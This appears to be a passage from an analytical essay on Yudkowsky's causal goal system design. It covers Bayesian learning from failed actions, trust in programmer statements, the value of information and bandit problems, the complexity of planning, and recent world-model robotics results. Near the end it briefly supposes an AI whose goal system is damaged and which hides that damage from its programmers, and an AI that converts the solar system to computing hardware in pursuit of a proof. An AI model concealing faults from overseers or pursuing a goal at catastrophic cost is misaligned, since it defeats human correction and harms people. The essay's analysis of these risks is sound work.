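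Yudkowsky argues that the AI doesn't need something like pain or frustration to keep it from flashing the monitor forever. He describes pain, in its most basic form, as negative feedback that makes an animal less likely to repeat whatever led to harm. The AI gets the same result without a separate mechanism, since it wanted to flash the monitor only because it expected a noise, and it no longer expects one.

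Human pain also signals damage and forces a person to attend to it. Yudkowsky thinks reasoning can serve this purpose too. In his example, an AI crossing a room gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that it should have looked at the floor, and give more weight to the habits of thought that favored looking. If it has broken a toe, it can predict that walking on the fracture will make later trips harder, and have the toe repaired. This seems right for an AI that understands its own body. But pain also protects animals that don't know what is wrong with them, and an AI with a poor model of itself would lack that protection.

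How long the AI persists depends on how reliable it expects the action to be. If it had expected a flash to work only half the time, each failure would have halved the odds instead of dividing them by 20, and the AI would have given up after eight failures instead of two. An action that the AI expects to work nearly every time is more attractive at first, but a single failure is stronger evidence against it.

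A failed action can also be evidence against more general beliefs. If the AI had derived its hypothesis from a broader theory about light and sound, the silence would also lower its confidence in that theory and raise its confidence in any theory that predicted the silence.

But Bayes' theorem only divides confidence among the hypotheses the agent has thought of. The AI had noticed that dim flashes bring quieter noises after a longer wait. A monitor is much dimmer than lightning, so its flash may have caused a noise too faint to hear. An AI that considered this would lose less confidence in the general claim that flashes cause noise, and would look for a brighter lamp. The lamp wouldn't cause a noise either, but this AI would have drawn the better conclusion from the evidence it had.

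### Persisting with something that rarely works

Some of Yudkowsky's readers worried that an AI with benevolence as its only final goal would be too "utilitarian" to be curious. They feared it would explore only when it expected a particular answer, or would stop after a few attempts found nothing. Giving up after a couple of failures would be a mistake, because curiosity usually leads nowhere but occasionally leads to a great discovery.

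He replies that the AI can value exploration as a subgoal if it believes that exploring in general sometimes leads to valuable discoveries, even if it can't predict what they will be. The AI also has to know in advance that exploration nearly always fails. Suppose it is 98% confident that curiosity leads to a valuable discovery once in every thousand tries. Its confidence will then fall to 97% only after 416 failures in a row, to 90% after 1,694, and to 10% after 6,086.

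The AI's confidence falls slowly because it expected most tries to fail. Even if curiosity works exactly as described, there is a 66% chance that the first 416 tries will all fail, so the failures are very weak evidence against it. If the programmers had instead claimed that curiosity works half the time, six failures would have lowered the AI's confidence from 98% to about 43%. Programmers who want the AI to persist therefore have a reason to claim only a modest success rate for curiosity.

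Whether the AI keeps exploring depends on the stakes. If a discovery is worth 10,000 and each try subtracts 1, a try is worth 10 × *p* − 1, which is positive as long as *p* is above 10%. The AI would give up after about 6,086 failures. That is sensible if the programmers were right, but if they were wrong, the AI has wasted all those tries because of what they told it.

### Learning from what people say

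A young AI hasn't had time to discover for itself that curiosity is useful. Its programmers can simply tell it. Yudkowsky calls such a statement a *programmer affirmation*, and the AI treats it as it would treat any other evidence. (He extends the idea to statements about the final goals themselves, which raise problems of their own.)

Suppose the AI starts out 10% confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say so 90% of the time if it is true and once in 10,000 times if it is false. In 100,000 such cases, they would say it 9,000 times when it is true and 9 times when it is false. Hearing the statement once therefore raises the AI's confidence from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or about 99.9%.

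This depends mostly on how rarely the programmers say false things:

| Chance that the programmers affirm it if it is false | The AI's confidence after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the programmers are equally likely to make the statement whether it is true or false, so the AI learns nothing from it.

The AI also treats the programmers' silence as evidence. It expects them to say nothing about curiosity 9% of the time if curiosity leads to discoveries and about 20% of the time if it doesn't, so if nobody mentions the subject, its confidence that curiosity leads to discoveries drops from 10% to just under 5%. Yudkowsky describes this as a small, unintended deduction. Such deductions could accumulate, since programmers will leave most things unsaid, and an AI that is wrong about why they are silent will draw the wrong conclusion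 each time.

The table also shows why programmers shouldn't exaggerate. If they call statements 99% certain and one in five turns out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. When they later are 99% sure that something is dangerous, the AI will take them to be 80% sure, and they will have no stronger way to say it. Sounding more alarmed won't help unless the AI has found that they sound alarmed mainly when something is wrong.

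Programmers damage an AI's trust more by lying than by being wrong. If they make an honest mistake about curiosity, that is little evidence of whether their methods for checking mistakes are sound. But if they lie about curiosity, they may well tell further lies to protect the first, including the lie that programmers can be trusted. An AI that understands people will expect this, so a single lie about something basic could lead it to doubt nearly everything it has been told.

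The AI's belief that its programmers are reliable comes at first from the programmers. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular, but he doesn't think it is fatal, because the AI can test the belief. If the programmers label a hundred statements 95% certain and about 95 turn out to be true, they were right about their own reliability. Once the AI has enough evidence of its own for something they told it, the statement becomes an ordinary belief that no longer depends on their word.

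Reassurance, however, can't remove a suspicion the AI has formed on other grounds. Trustworthy and untrustworthy programmers alike will say that they are trustworthy, so hearing it shouldn't change how much the AI trusts them. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that reads about human nature on the internet and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are too biased for their stated confidences to be worth much. He says that its confidence in anything they affirm will then never exceed 99.8%, unless it finds independent reasons to trust them.

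The effect is larger for surprising statements. Suppose the biased programmers would affirm the value of curiosity 90% of the time, whether or not curiosity was valuable. Curiosity is useless in 90,000 of the 100,000 cases, and the programmers are biased in 180 of those. They affirm its value anyway in 162. Adding these to the 9 honest errors leaves the AI with a confidence of 9,000/9,171, or about 98.1%. A statement the AI thought unlikely is also evidence that the people making it are unreliable, so the AI's probability that the programmers are biased rises from 0.2% to about 2%.

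Testing is also limited because the AI can check only the statements within its reach, and programmers will sometimes have to tell a young AI that a behaviour will turn out to be good for reasons it can't yet follow. If the programmers have been right about simple questions, that is some evidence that they are right about hard ones, but people who are careful about facts can still be badly mistaken about what will benefit everyone.

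### Do later attempts change the first decision?

In the lightning example, the AI considers one flash at a time, without planning in advance what it will do if the first flash fails. Yudkowsky conjectured that an agent that took all its expected later attempts into account would always make the same first decision as an agent that considered only the first attempt. He called this being "mathematically consistent under reflection", said he couldn't be bothered to prove it, and offered to print the name of anyone who sent him a proof or a disproof.

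The conjecture is true if the agent needs only one success. Let *p* be its confidence that the action works at all, *r* how often the action succeeds if it does work, V the value of success and *c* the cost of a try. The first try is worth *p* × *r* × V − *c*. If it fails, the agent's confidence falls to

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

This is always lower than *p* unless the agent was certain, so each try is worth less than the one before. The option to try again therefore doesn't change whether the agent should make the first try. If the first try isn't worth making, none of the later ones will be, and planning to make them can only make things worse. If the first try is worth making, later ones can't change that, because the agent is free to stop.

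Suppose the AI's confidence is 10%, the reliability is 95%, the payoff is 100 and the penalty per try is 10, ignoring stray lightning. The first try is worth 9.5 − 10 = −0.5. If it fails, the AI's confidence falls to about 0.55%, and a second try is worth about −9.5. An AI whose goal is one noise should therefore leave the monitor alone, however far ahead it plans.

Now suppose that every noise is worth 100, and that the AI has time for two flashes. With probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%, the first flash brings a noise. The AI then knows that flashing works, since a flash brings no noise if the hypothesis is false, and the second flash is worth 95 − 10 = 85. If the first flash fails, the AI stops. The plan is therefore worth

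−0.5 + 0.095 × 85 ≈ 7.6

The first flash is worthwhile only because a second is available, so the conjecture is false when success can be repeated. With no further flashes available, flashing is worthwhile only if the AI is more than 10.5% confident that it works. This threshold falls to 5.7% with one more flash available and to 1.2% with nine more.

This changes Yudkowsky's example too. After two failures, the differential desirability of a third flash was −0.07. But if the AI has a use for a second noise, also worth 100, a success on the third flash would let it make the second noise at a gain of about 93. The chance of such a success is 0.94%, which adds about 0.88 to the value of the third flash, so the AI should try once more before giving up.

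Yudkowsky seems to have been thinking of an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds once, and he was right about that agent. But a curious agent still needs more discoveries after its first, and the first is evidence that exploring is worthwhile.

An agent that needs only one success can still go wrong by evaluating one try at a time if it has more than one action to choose from. Suppose that one of two identical buttons rings a bell worth 100, and that each press subtracts 60 from the total. The first press alone has an expected value of 50 − 60 = −10. If the bell doesn't ring, the agent knows that the other button will ring it, and pressing that one is worth 40. The whole plan is therefore worth −10 + 0.5 × 40 = 10. The proof doesn't apply here because failing with one button raises the expected value of pressing the other.

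### Information as a subgoal

The first flash has extra value because the AI can learn from it. Without the first flash, the AI would refuse the second, which would have an expected value of −0.5. After the first flash, the AI makes the second only when it knows that flashing works, which adds 0.095 × 85 ≈ 8.08 to the AI's expected value. Decision theorists call such a gain the *value of information*. The farmer's glance at his barometer had value for the same reason.

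An AI that treated the 9.5% as a fixed success rate would miss this. It would expect to lose 0.5 on each flash and see no point in experimenting. To see that experimenting is worthwhile, it has to remember that the 9.5% combines a 10% confidence that flashing works with a 95% success rate if it does. Evidence can move the 10% to nearly 100% or nearly 0, but the 95% describes chance that will remain however much the AI learns.

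Statisticians have studied this kind of choice since 1933. It is now called the *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In the simplest version, a gambler chooses repeatedly between an option whose average payoff he knows and one whose payoff he can learn only by trying it. For the AI, leaving the monitor alone is the known option, and flashing it is the unknown one. Clayton and Berry point out that this version is equivalent to deciding when to stop sampling the unknown option. The gambler learns nothing from the known option, so once it becomes the better choice, he has no reason to return to the unknown one.

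The order and number of the plays still matter. In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) let the value of a success depend on when it comes, and describe the best strategies for a broad class of such schedules. Their result extends 1956 work by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, who gave every success within a fixed number of plays the same value. The AI with time for two flashes faces a small problem of that sort, so the mathematics needed to test Yudkowsky's conjecture was 45 years old when he made it. He wrote that a quick search had turned up nothing on how a failed action disconfirms the belief behind it, and asked readers for better search terms, of which "bandit problem" is one.

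In 1999 the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Dearden, Nir Friedman and David Andre also presented a method in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment and counts the value of exploring when it chooses an action. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (1999, online copy dated 2013) describes its estimates as "myopic", since they leave out what the agent might learn through a whole series of later decisions. It names a calculation that includes this later learning as the most challenging direction for future work, and suggests treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state.

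The change to Bellman's equation is small. The value of a situation now depends on *b*, the agent's beliefs, as well as on the state of the world *s*:

V_t(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × V_{t+1}(s′, b′) ]

R is now the gain the agent expects given its beliefs, and *b*′ is what it will believe after it sees the result. For the AI with two flashes, its beliefs after the first flash are worth 85 if it heard a noise, because it will flash again, and 0 if it heard nothing, because it won't. The first flash subtracts 10 and has a 9.5% chance of producing a noise, which adds 100 and a further gain of 85, so the flash is worth −10 + 0.095 × 185 ≈ 7.6, as before.

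*Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explains that an agent that plans in this way "considers the effects of its own future changes in belief". Yudkowsky's conjecture would have made considering those effects unnecessary. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) calls the state and the belief together a "hyper-state". There are usually far too many hyper-states to work through, so practical methods have to approximate.

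Bayesian inference also gives a better answer to the worry about curiosity than Yudkowsky's. The agent needs no drive to explore, and nobody has to tell it that exploring is useful. It values information because it expects information to improve its decisions, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains in its account of the best possible policy. Curiosity is then an ordinary subgoal, and the system is still cleanly causal. But the agent can only value learning about possibilities it already represents, so programmers could still help a young AI by telling it that there is more to discover than it has imagined.

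Having to learn whether flashing works still lowers the value the AI can expect, from 17 to 7.6. If it had known from the start, it would have flashed twice when flashing works and not at all when it doesn't, which is worth 0.10 × 170 = 17 on average.

### How current systems handle uncertainty about their models

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model from experience and then uses it to plan or practise. Most recent systems use neural networks as models and don't apply Bayes' theorem directly. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on different samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are missing. The networks in an ensemble trained only on the storm would probably make similar predictions about what follows a flash of lightning, but different ones about what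 follows a flash of the monitor.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) uses this disagreement to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. It separates this from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the chance variation that would remain even with unlimited data. The AI's uncertainty about whether flashes cause noise is epistemic, while its uncertainty about which flashes will be among the 5% that fail anyway is aleatoric. Each network in the ensemble predicts a spread of outcomes, which captures the aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the networks' predictions measure the epistemic uncertainty.

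The two need different treatment because an agent that practises inside a faulty model may learn to exploit the faults, choosing actions that score well in the model but badly in the world. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore stop an imagined sequence of events as soon as the networks disagree by more than a fixed amount, or when small errors have added up over many steps. As the robot gathers more data, the model usually becomes reliable in more situations, so the agent can plan further ahead.

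They report that a small one-wheeled robot trained in this way learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world practice and substantially outperformed a standard controller. A related method trains a filter that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones and avoids situations where the model is unsure. It reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, but it doesn't guarantee safety. These results come from the researchers' own robots and simulations, where a wrong prediction is usually followed quickly by a fall. Feedback on a model of what benefits people would be much slower and less certain.

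Others have found the same kind of cut-off useful. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains five prediction heads, each on its own sample of the data, and uses their disagreement to set how far ahead the model predicts. In one experiment in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that planned without such a cut-off did worse than the policy the researchers had started from.

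The same disagreement can also encourage exploration. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two earlier systems that use it in opposite ways. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, so the agent keeps to what it knows. Plan2Explore rewards the agent for reaching places where the networks disagree, so it gathers data there and builds a model it can later use for many tasks. The difference makes sense if MOPO's agent has to act on the data it already has, while Plan2Explore's is free to experiment. An agent that planned over its own beliefs could in principle do both for the same reason, since it would explore only when it could use what it learned.

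*EpicWorldModel* (2026) combines the two aims in one score. Its planner samples several possible futures for each plan and rates the plan by how close it comes to the goal, plus a bonus, weighted by a number β, for how much the samples differ. *UBP2* (2026), a method for agents that learn what to aim for from people's preferences, also uses disagreement between models to guide exploration. For its models of the environment, it uses a measure that mixes ignorance with chance. That worked well enough in its experiments, but a bonus for disagreement could in principle keep drawing an agent to random events from which it can learn nothing more.

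A fixed bonus also differs from the value of information because it doesn't depend on whether the agent can use what it learns. In the lightning example, learning whether flashes work was worth 8.08 when the AI had one more flash to make, and would be worth nothing if it had none. A bonus that depends only on disagreement would be the same in both cases. An agent that keeps collecting it after the knowledge has become useless has a second final goal, even if a minor one, and is no longer purely a causal goal system. *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?* (2025) similarly criticizes current exploration strategies for having no direct connection to what optimal exploration requires, though they work well in practice.

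## Can the calculation be done, and what goes wrong when it is approximated?

Yudkowsky did not expect a causal goal system to need much extra computing power. Before a major action, the AI would check that every goal the action serves still holds. People can't do this for everything they do, because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, but he thought the check would take a trivial amount of computing power on silicon chips.

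His claim that a well-designed causal system is never more than 1% slower than an associative one only compares the two designs. If the associative system needed a thousand years to choose an action, the causal system could take ten years longer and still satisfy the claim.

The comparison also depends on how the causal system makes its predictions. If it stores a probability for each predictive link and multiplies along the chain, it does about as much arithmetic as an associative system, and the claim is plausible. But multiplying along the chain led the traveller to prefer the last train, which always reaches the airport after her flight has left. To avoid that mistake, she has to account for everything about her journey that affects whether she catches the flight, which is a much larger calculation.

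### The size of the calculation

Ten possible acts at each of ten steps already make ten billion plans. If each act can also turn out in ten ways, every step multiplies the possibilities by 100, and ten steps give

(10 × 10)^10 = 10^20

paths. A computer that examined a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years.

Many of these paths usually lead to the same state, and backward induction computes each state's value only once per step. With 1,000 possible states, the agent has to consider 10 acts and 10 outcomes for each state at each of the ten steps. That makes a million calculations, which the same computer would finish in a thousandth of a second.

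But the number of states also grows quickly. Suppose the agent describes the world with 50 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the door is locked and whether the trains are running. There are 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations of these facts, and backward induction would now take about 36 years. Each extra fact doubles the time, so a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more facts in the same time. That total of 70 is still fewer than the facts worth knowing about an ordinary kitchen.

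### What the theorems prove

A cleverer method might avoid going through the states one by one. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for every problem in a large class called NP, including many for which decades of work have found none. Most experts doubt that any NP-hard problem can be solved efficiently, but nobody has proved that none can.

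*The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A *Bayesian network* is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Such a network is a natural way to write down an agent's predictive links.

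The proof turns logic puzzles into networks, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A puzzle might have 50 switches and a list of rules, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". In the network, a coin toss sets each switch, and a bell rings if the switches satisfy every rule. The probability that the bell rings is the number of solutions divided by 2^50. An agent that could always calculate such probabilities efficiently could therefore tell efficiently whether any such puzzle has a solution.

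An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true probability that the bell rings would also solve the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the bell never rings, so the estimate must be zero. If it has a solution, the estimate must be above zero. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that approximation is hard in general, even when the estimate only has to be within a fixed margin, such as 0.1, of one variable's probability given the values of others.

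Random sampling does not solve this. The agent can simulate the network many times and keep only the runs that match its evidence. But if it has heard the bell, and the bell rings in one run out of 10^15, it will almost never get a run it can use.

These results concern only prediction, but an agent also has to choose a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Researchers had long known that an agent can find the best policy in polynomial time if it always knows the full state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the problem is *PSPACE-complete* if the agent sees only part of the state, as nearly every real agent does, and plans for a limited number of steps. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and experts believe they are harder than any problem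 in NP.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, even after unlimited computing in advance, an agent with limited time and memory probably could not always carry out the best policy. Subgoals are results computed in advance, so a manageable store of them probably can't fully replace planning.

The polynomial-time result for an agent that sees everything applies only to problems that list every state explicitly, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* makes clear. With 50 true-or-false facts, that list has about 10^15 entries. Other problems come as a compact description of how the facts change. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that, for some of these, finding the best policy provably takes more than polynomial time, a result that doesn't depend on assuming P ≠ NP. Settling for a policy short enough to write down makes planning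 with partial information easier in theory, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places even this task in a class that includes all of NP.

Planning with partial information is *undecidable* when the number of steps has no limit, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits the proof to Madani and colleagues, who in 1999 considered whether any policy does better than a given target.

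Undecidability is less serious for an agent that cares less about the distant future. Suppose the most it can gain is 1 at the first step, and 1% less at each step after that. Everything after the first 1,000 steps is then worth less than 0.005 in total, out of a possible 100. The agent can ignore those later steps and plan for only the first 1,000, which is still very hard but no longer undecidable.

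The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent *AIXI* does the calculation in full. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, learns by Bayes' theorem and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's choices, or even be guaranteed to approach them given unlimited time.

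Part of the difficulty is that two actions can have exactly the same value. AIXI can take either, but a program may never be able to establish that they are tied. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and they also change the definition of value. A program can then eventually settle on a good enough action, but it can't tell when it has done so.

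AIXI has this problem largely because it starts out knowing so little about its environment. According to Leike and Hutter, an agent that already knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal policy, although this may take an impractically long time. A causal goal system with a narrower world model could avoid the problem, but it couldn't learn anything that its hypotheses leave out.

### Do real problems avoid the worst case?

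All these theorems are about the worst case. They rule out methods that work efficiently on *every* problem of a given kind, but an agent may never meet the difficult ones. *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990, online copy dated 2022) calls inference "almost certainly intractable" but presents a sampling method that is efficient "in many circumstances".

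Some network structures make the calculation easy. Suppose 50 facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before it. The agent can find the probability of the last fact with four multiplications for each of the 49 links, or 196 in all, even though the facts have about 10^15 possible combinations. The amount of computation grows mainly with the number of variables the agent has to consider together, which computer scientists measure by the network's *tree width*.

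Chance can also make the calculation easier. Huggins describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that is efficient as long as no event's probability depends too heavily on its causes. In the lightning example, if flashing the monitor really caused noise, it would raise the chance of a noise from 0.95% to 95%, a factor of 100. Without the stray lightning, the chance would rise from zero, and no finite factor would be large enough. The bell in the puzzle is equally extreme, since the switches determine exactly whether it rings. This is awkward for planning, because the most useful actions are the ones that nearly always work.

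An agent can also decide how long to think. Yudkowsky treats improving a plan as an action like any other, worth taking if the expected gain exceeds the value lost by taking it. Suppose the commuter's best plan so far is worth 86, and looking up another route would lower that by 1 but has a 10% chance of finding a route that is better by 15. The expected net gain from looking is 0.10 × 15 − 1 = 0.5, so she should look. If the chance were 5%, the net gain would be −0.25, and she should leave without looking.

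But she has to guess the 10%, and a better guess would also take time, so at some point she has to rely on a rule of thumb. Knowing when to stop also doesn't make her plan a good one, since an agent might be right to stop thinking just because it can't expect to make any progress.

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) more directly challenges the hope that an agent can simply approximate. It addresses cognitive scientists whose theories require the brain to do Bayesian calculations too large for any brain. They usually defend these theories by saying that the brain approximates the calculations, but Kwisthout and colleagues argue that approximating them is generally intractable too.

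Their example is finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation nearly as probable as the best one. They argue that when an approximate method does well in practice, it is because the problems it was used on came from an easier class. A modeller who relies on such a method should identify the class, such as networks with a small tree width. The exact calculation may be tractable for that class too.

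The same argument applies to a causal goal system whose designers say only that it will use heuristics. This doesn't mean the system must fail. People have finite brains and still make useful plans, so many everyday problems must be manageable. But designers would need to know which problems their own system can manage, and Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that researchers know less about what makes approximate inference tractable than about what makes exact inference tractable.

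An AI also partly chooses the problems it faces. If it invents new technology, it may create situations where approximations that used to work no longer do. The designers then have no general guarantee about how far its actions will fall short of its final goals.

### Shortcuts and the errors they bring

Yudkowsky accepted that a working mind would need shortcuts. One is to use different methods for inventing a plan and for checking it. Inventing a plan means going through many possibilities, so the AI uses quick rules based on only part of the situation. It then checks the finished plan's wider consequences before acting.

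This can save a lot of time. Suppose the AI considers 10,000 plans, and for each plan a quick rule takes a thousandth of a second and a full check takes a second. Running the full check on every plan would take nearly three hours. Applying the quick rule to every plan and the full check only to the plan it ranks highest would take about 11 seconds.

Even a full check has a *predictive horizon*, a limit on how far ahead and how widely the AI looks for consequences. An AI that knows about gravity and human bodies could still drop a refrigerator from a third-floor window onto someone if it gave the act no more thought than it would give to opening a bottle of Coke. Yudkowsky therefore adds a quick test to identify actions that may have large or irreversible effects. For instance, the amount of matter an action affects is a simple clue that the AI should look further. He warns that an early AI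 could be far worse than people at recognising dangerous actions, because human brains do an enormous amount of pattern recognition with little extra effort.

The final check also can't fully make up for bad rules. Suppose the rules ignore something important, so that 99% of the plans they produce are harmful, and that the check catches 99% of the harmful plans and passes all the good ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 9,900 are harmful, and 99 of these get through along with the 100 good ones, so about half the plans that pass are harmful. The cancer test gave a surprising answer for the same reason. Yudkowsky made the general point without numbers and called this division of labour between the rules and the check an interim solution.

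A check on individual actions can also miss an effect that is spread over many of them. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that clears one bit throughout its memory by making a million small decisions, none large enough to attract attention. He suggests sampling small decisions at random and looking for unexpected patterns, but he doubts that any AI capable of harming a person would still have this fault.

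Stored subgoals cause a different problem, since they can remain after the reasons for them are gone. When the commuter's office closes for a holiday, every step towards getting there should lose its value at once. If she has stored the value of each step separately, she may buy a train ticket before she has updated the value of that step. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI records where each stored subgoal came from, so that it can cancel the subgoal when the reason disappears, and rechecks the whole chain before acting.

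The claim that rechecking takes little computation seems right if rechecking means consulting these records. Following ten links back from the ticket to the pay takes almost no time, but it only confirms that she still believes going to the office will earn her money. To learn about the holiday, she has to look at a calendar, and the office might also have flooded or moved. Checking whether a link is still true requires solving the hard problem of prediction again.

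Habits can also persist when circumstances change. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer asks the AI for the time on many evenings over eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. The AI gets into the habit of starting its answer with "six". One day he asks at 7:13, and it replies "Six-thirteen PM". Yudkowsky chose a mistake no person would make because he thought people were too quick to imagine an AI becoming attached to power or survival, as a human might. Saying "six" is not one of the AI's goals, and the habit is a fault by its own standards. It could try to predict which habits will fail in new circumstances and quickly check its answers before giving them.

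Some stored rules, which Yudkowsky calls *injunctions*, should override the AI's latest calculation. Suppose a young AI has a rule against physically harming anyone, but calculates that it should make an exception. If such calculations are right 10% of the time, with a gain of 10, and wrong 90% of the time, with a loss of 100, the expected value of making the exception is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so the AI should keep to the rule. The system can still be cleanly causal, because the rule gets its value from a prediction about how often the AI's reasoning goes wrong.

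### Do these errors shrink as intelligence grows?

Yudkowsky called errors of this kind "non-malicious mistakes", because the AI fails by the standard of its own goals. He considered them among the least frightening failures. He argued that the AI learns from each one and makes fewer of them as it grows more intelligent. He also expected programmers to see many harmless mistakes in the laboratory before a catastrophic one.

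He applies this to a well-known disaster scenario, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. If the proof is only a subgoal of helping people, he says, an AI clever enough to do this would also notice that it defeats the purpose. (The answer fails if the programmers made the proof a final goal.)

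This is convincing for obvious mistakes, but more capable agents also attempt longer plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each goes as predicted 99.9% of the time. The plan fails about 1% of the time. If the agent improves to 99.99% per step but takes on a 1,000-step plan, it fails about 9.5% of the time, nearly ten times as often, even though it makes a tenth as many errors per step. The agent can often notice a failed step and replan, but not if the error is hidden or irreversible.

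Yudkowsky did not want designers to rely on his reassurance. He describes a "Nightmare Scenario" in which a young AI makes an innocent error that wrecks its goal system, and the programmers don't notice until the AI is able to hide the damage. He says an AI that might cause real harm should put off dangerous actions until it is capable enough, even if this takes years.

Recent experiments with robots test part of his claim. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studies planners that compress camera images into lists of numbers and learn to predict how actions change those numbers. The model is called *latent* because it predicts in this compressed form. The planner predicts the next five steps for many possible sequences of actions and picks the sequence predicted to come closest to an image of the goal.

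Alrasheed and colleagues tested how far ahead this gives useful guidance by having each model compare an expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives. On simulated tasks, which took 16 to 53 steps, the models reliably rated the expert's actions higher only when the target was at most five to ten steps away. On recordings of real robots, the limit was zero to five steps. A ready-made planning model from V-JEPA 2, a system released in 2025, did little better than chance on those recordings when the target was ten steps away.

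Better prediction did not solve this. A prediction network 81 times larger predicted more accurately but had the same useful range. Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% with a target five steps away to 41% with one twenty steps away, where the learned model had reached 40%.

The fault lies in how the planner scores its options. To pick up an object, a robot may first have to move its gripper away from where it will end up. A five-step plan that does this can score worse than one that never reaches the goal, because the score measures how close the robot gets to the goal, not whether it is on the way there. So an agent can predict the next few steps perfectly and still choose badly, because it can't predict far enough ahead to work out what those steps are worth.

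Longer plans and nearer targets both helped:

| How the planner pursued a distant goal | Success |
|---|---|
| Imagination alone | 23% |
| Replanning from new observations | 30% |
| Imagining as far as the goal | 47% |
| Aiming at nearby subgoals taken from an expert | 76% |

Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that a larger prediction network isn't the same as a more intelligent agent. An intelligent agent would realise that it needed to look further ahead, or would find better subgoals. The table suggests that both would help. But imagining 30 steps takes six times as much computing as imagining five, and these planners got their best subgoals from an expert who already knew how to do the task.

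*PILOT* (2026) finds subgoals without an expert to guide each attempt. Given an instruction, a video model generates images of intermediate stages, which the planner uses as subgoals. A second model, trained to turn images and instructions into actions, suggests candidate actions. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations of each task for training, *PILOT* succeeded in 68.8% of trials across four tasks, compared with 13.8% when the second model controlled the arm directly. The images presumably show what usually happens when the task goes well, so the robot could still make the traveller's mistake when the usual route is blocked.

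One system can also propose actions for another to check, much as Yudkowsky suggested. Alrasheed and colleagues had a world model choose among eight actions proposed by a model similar to the one in *PILOT*. Success rose from 65% to 77% across 16 tasks. The world model can only help within its useful range, so this still falls far short of checking all the consequences.

Planning also has to be fast when the environment keeps changing while the system plans. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% on four simulated tasks, with planning 2.41 times faster than a rival system, INTACT. On the paper's new tests, the average success rate was 87.67% when the planner had to meet deadlines and 73.83% when conditions changed in ways it had not been trained for.

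Looking ahead is especially useful when the target moves. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes a robot that uses the predicted future position of a moving object. The robot succeeded in 76.7% of trials on one real task, while a robot that only reacted to what it saw never succeeded. On a second task, it succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 40% for a partly reactive method.

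These planners can search quickly because their compressed predictions take little compute, but the compression also makes the predictions hard to inspect. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, identifies this loss of "auditability" as the downside of the approach. The loss weakens the safeguard that Yudkowsky hoped harmless laboratory mistakes would provide. Programmers can see a robot drop a block, but they may not be able to tell which prediction caused the error, or whether the same fault would matter more elsewhere.

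## Can the final goals be specified?

A robot that drops a block has failed at its own task, and so has the AI that flashed its monitor and heard nothing. Each can compare the result with its goal, so a bad result is evidence that one of its predictions was wrong. Correcting that prediction also corrects the subgoals that depended on it.

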